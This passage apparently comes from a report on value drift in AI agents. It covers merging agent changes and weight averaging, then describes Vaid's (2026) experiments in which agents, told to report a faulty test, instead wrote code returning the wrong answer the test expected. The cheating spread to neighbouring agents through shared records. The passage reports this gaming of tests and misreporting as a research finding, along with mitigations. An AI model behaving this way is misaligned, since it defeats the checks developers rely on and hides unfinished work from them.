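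Developers can do something similar with an agent's notes, tools and instructions. Suppose two lines of the purchasing system have each made one useful and one harmful change, all in different files. If each of the four files is taken at random from one line or the other, one result in 16 has both useful changes and neither harmful one. Developers who know which changes are harmful can assemble this version directly. Otherwise they have to test the combinations, some of which may contain conflicts that neither line had.

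Developers can limit drift in a model's weights by averaging several versions that share the same origin. If m versions have moved equally far from the original in unrelated directions, their average is 1/√m times as far away, so averaging four versions halves the distance. But if the effects of weight changes simply add up, averaging also shrinks an improvement made in only one of the four versions to about a quarter of its size.

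Averaging does not remove a bias that all the versions share. This is a serious limitation, because such biases seemed to cause the clearest declines in the experiments with AI agents. If four copies learn from the same kind of harmless task and all become less likely to refuse, their average will be less likely to refuse too.

### Spread between working copies

Agents can also influence each other while they work, even when no weights or files are copied from one version to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed them not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

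In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

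The difference between 44% and 2% probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because cheating was more common in some networks than in others. Agents also had other reasons to cheat. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it cannot directly explain why 11% of a network cheated one round later. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

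In smaller experiments, Vaid controlled what each agent saw, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. When a shared record showed one teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, cheating by the model from the network experiment rose from 44% to 96%. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating spread even when a reviewer rejected the cheats. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them.

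The arrangement of links between agents may matter less than warnings. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. Vaid cautions that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

The models' weights never changed, so this was a spread of behaviour and not yet value drift. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In another experiment, agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

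Starting again with a fresh copy therefore seems to remove most of this influence, but only if that copy doesn't read the same record. If an accepted cheat stays in a shared memory, every new copy may learn from it, even if developers protect the original well. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. Developers could also stop agents from reading each other's work, but each agent would then have to discover every useful solution for itself.
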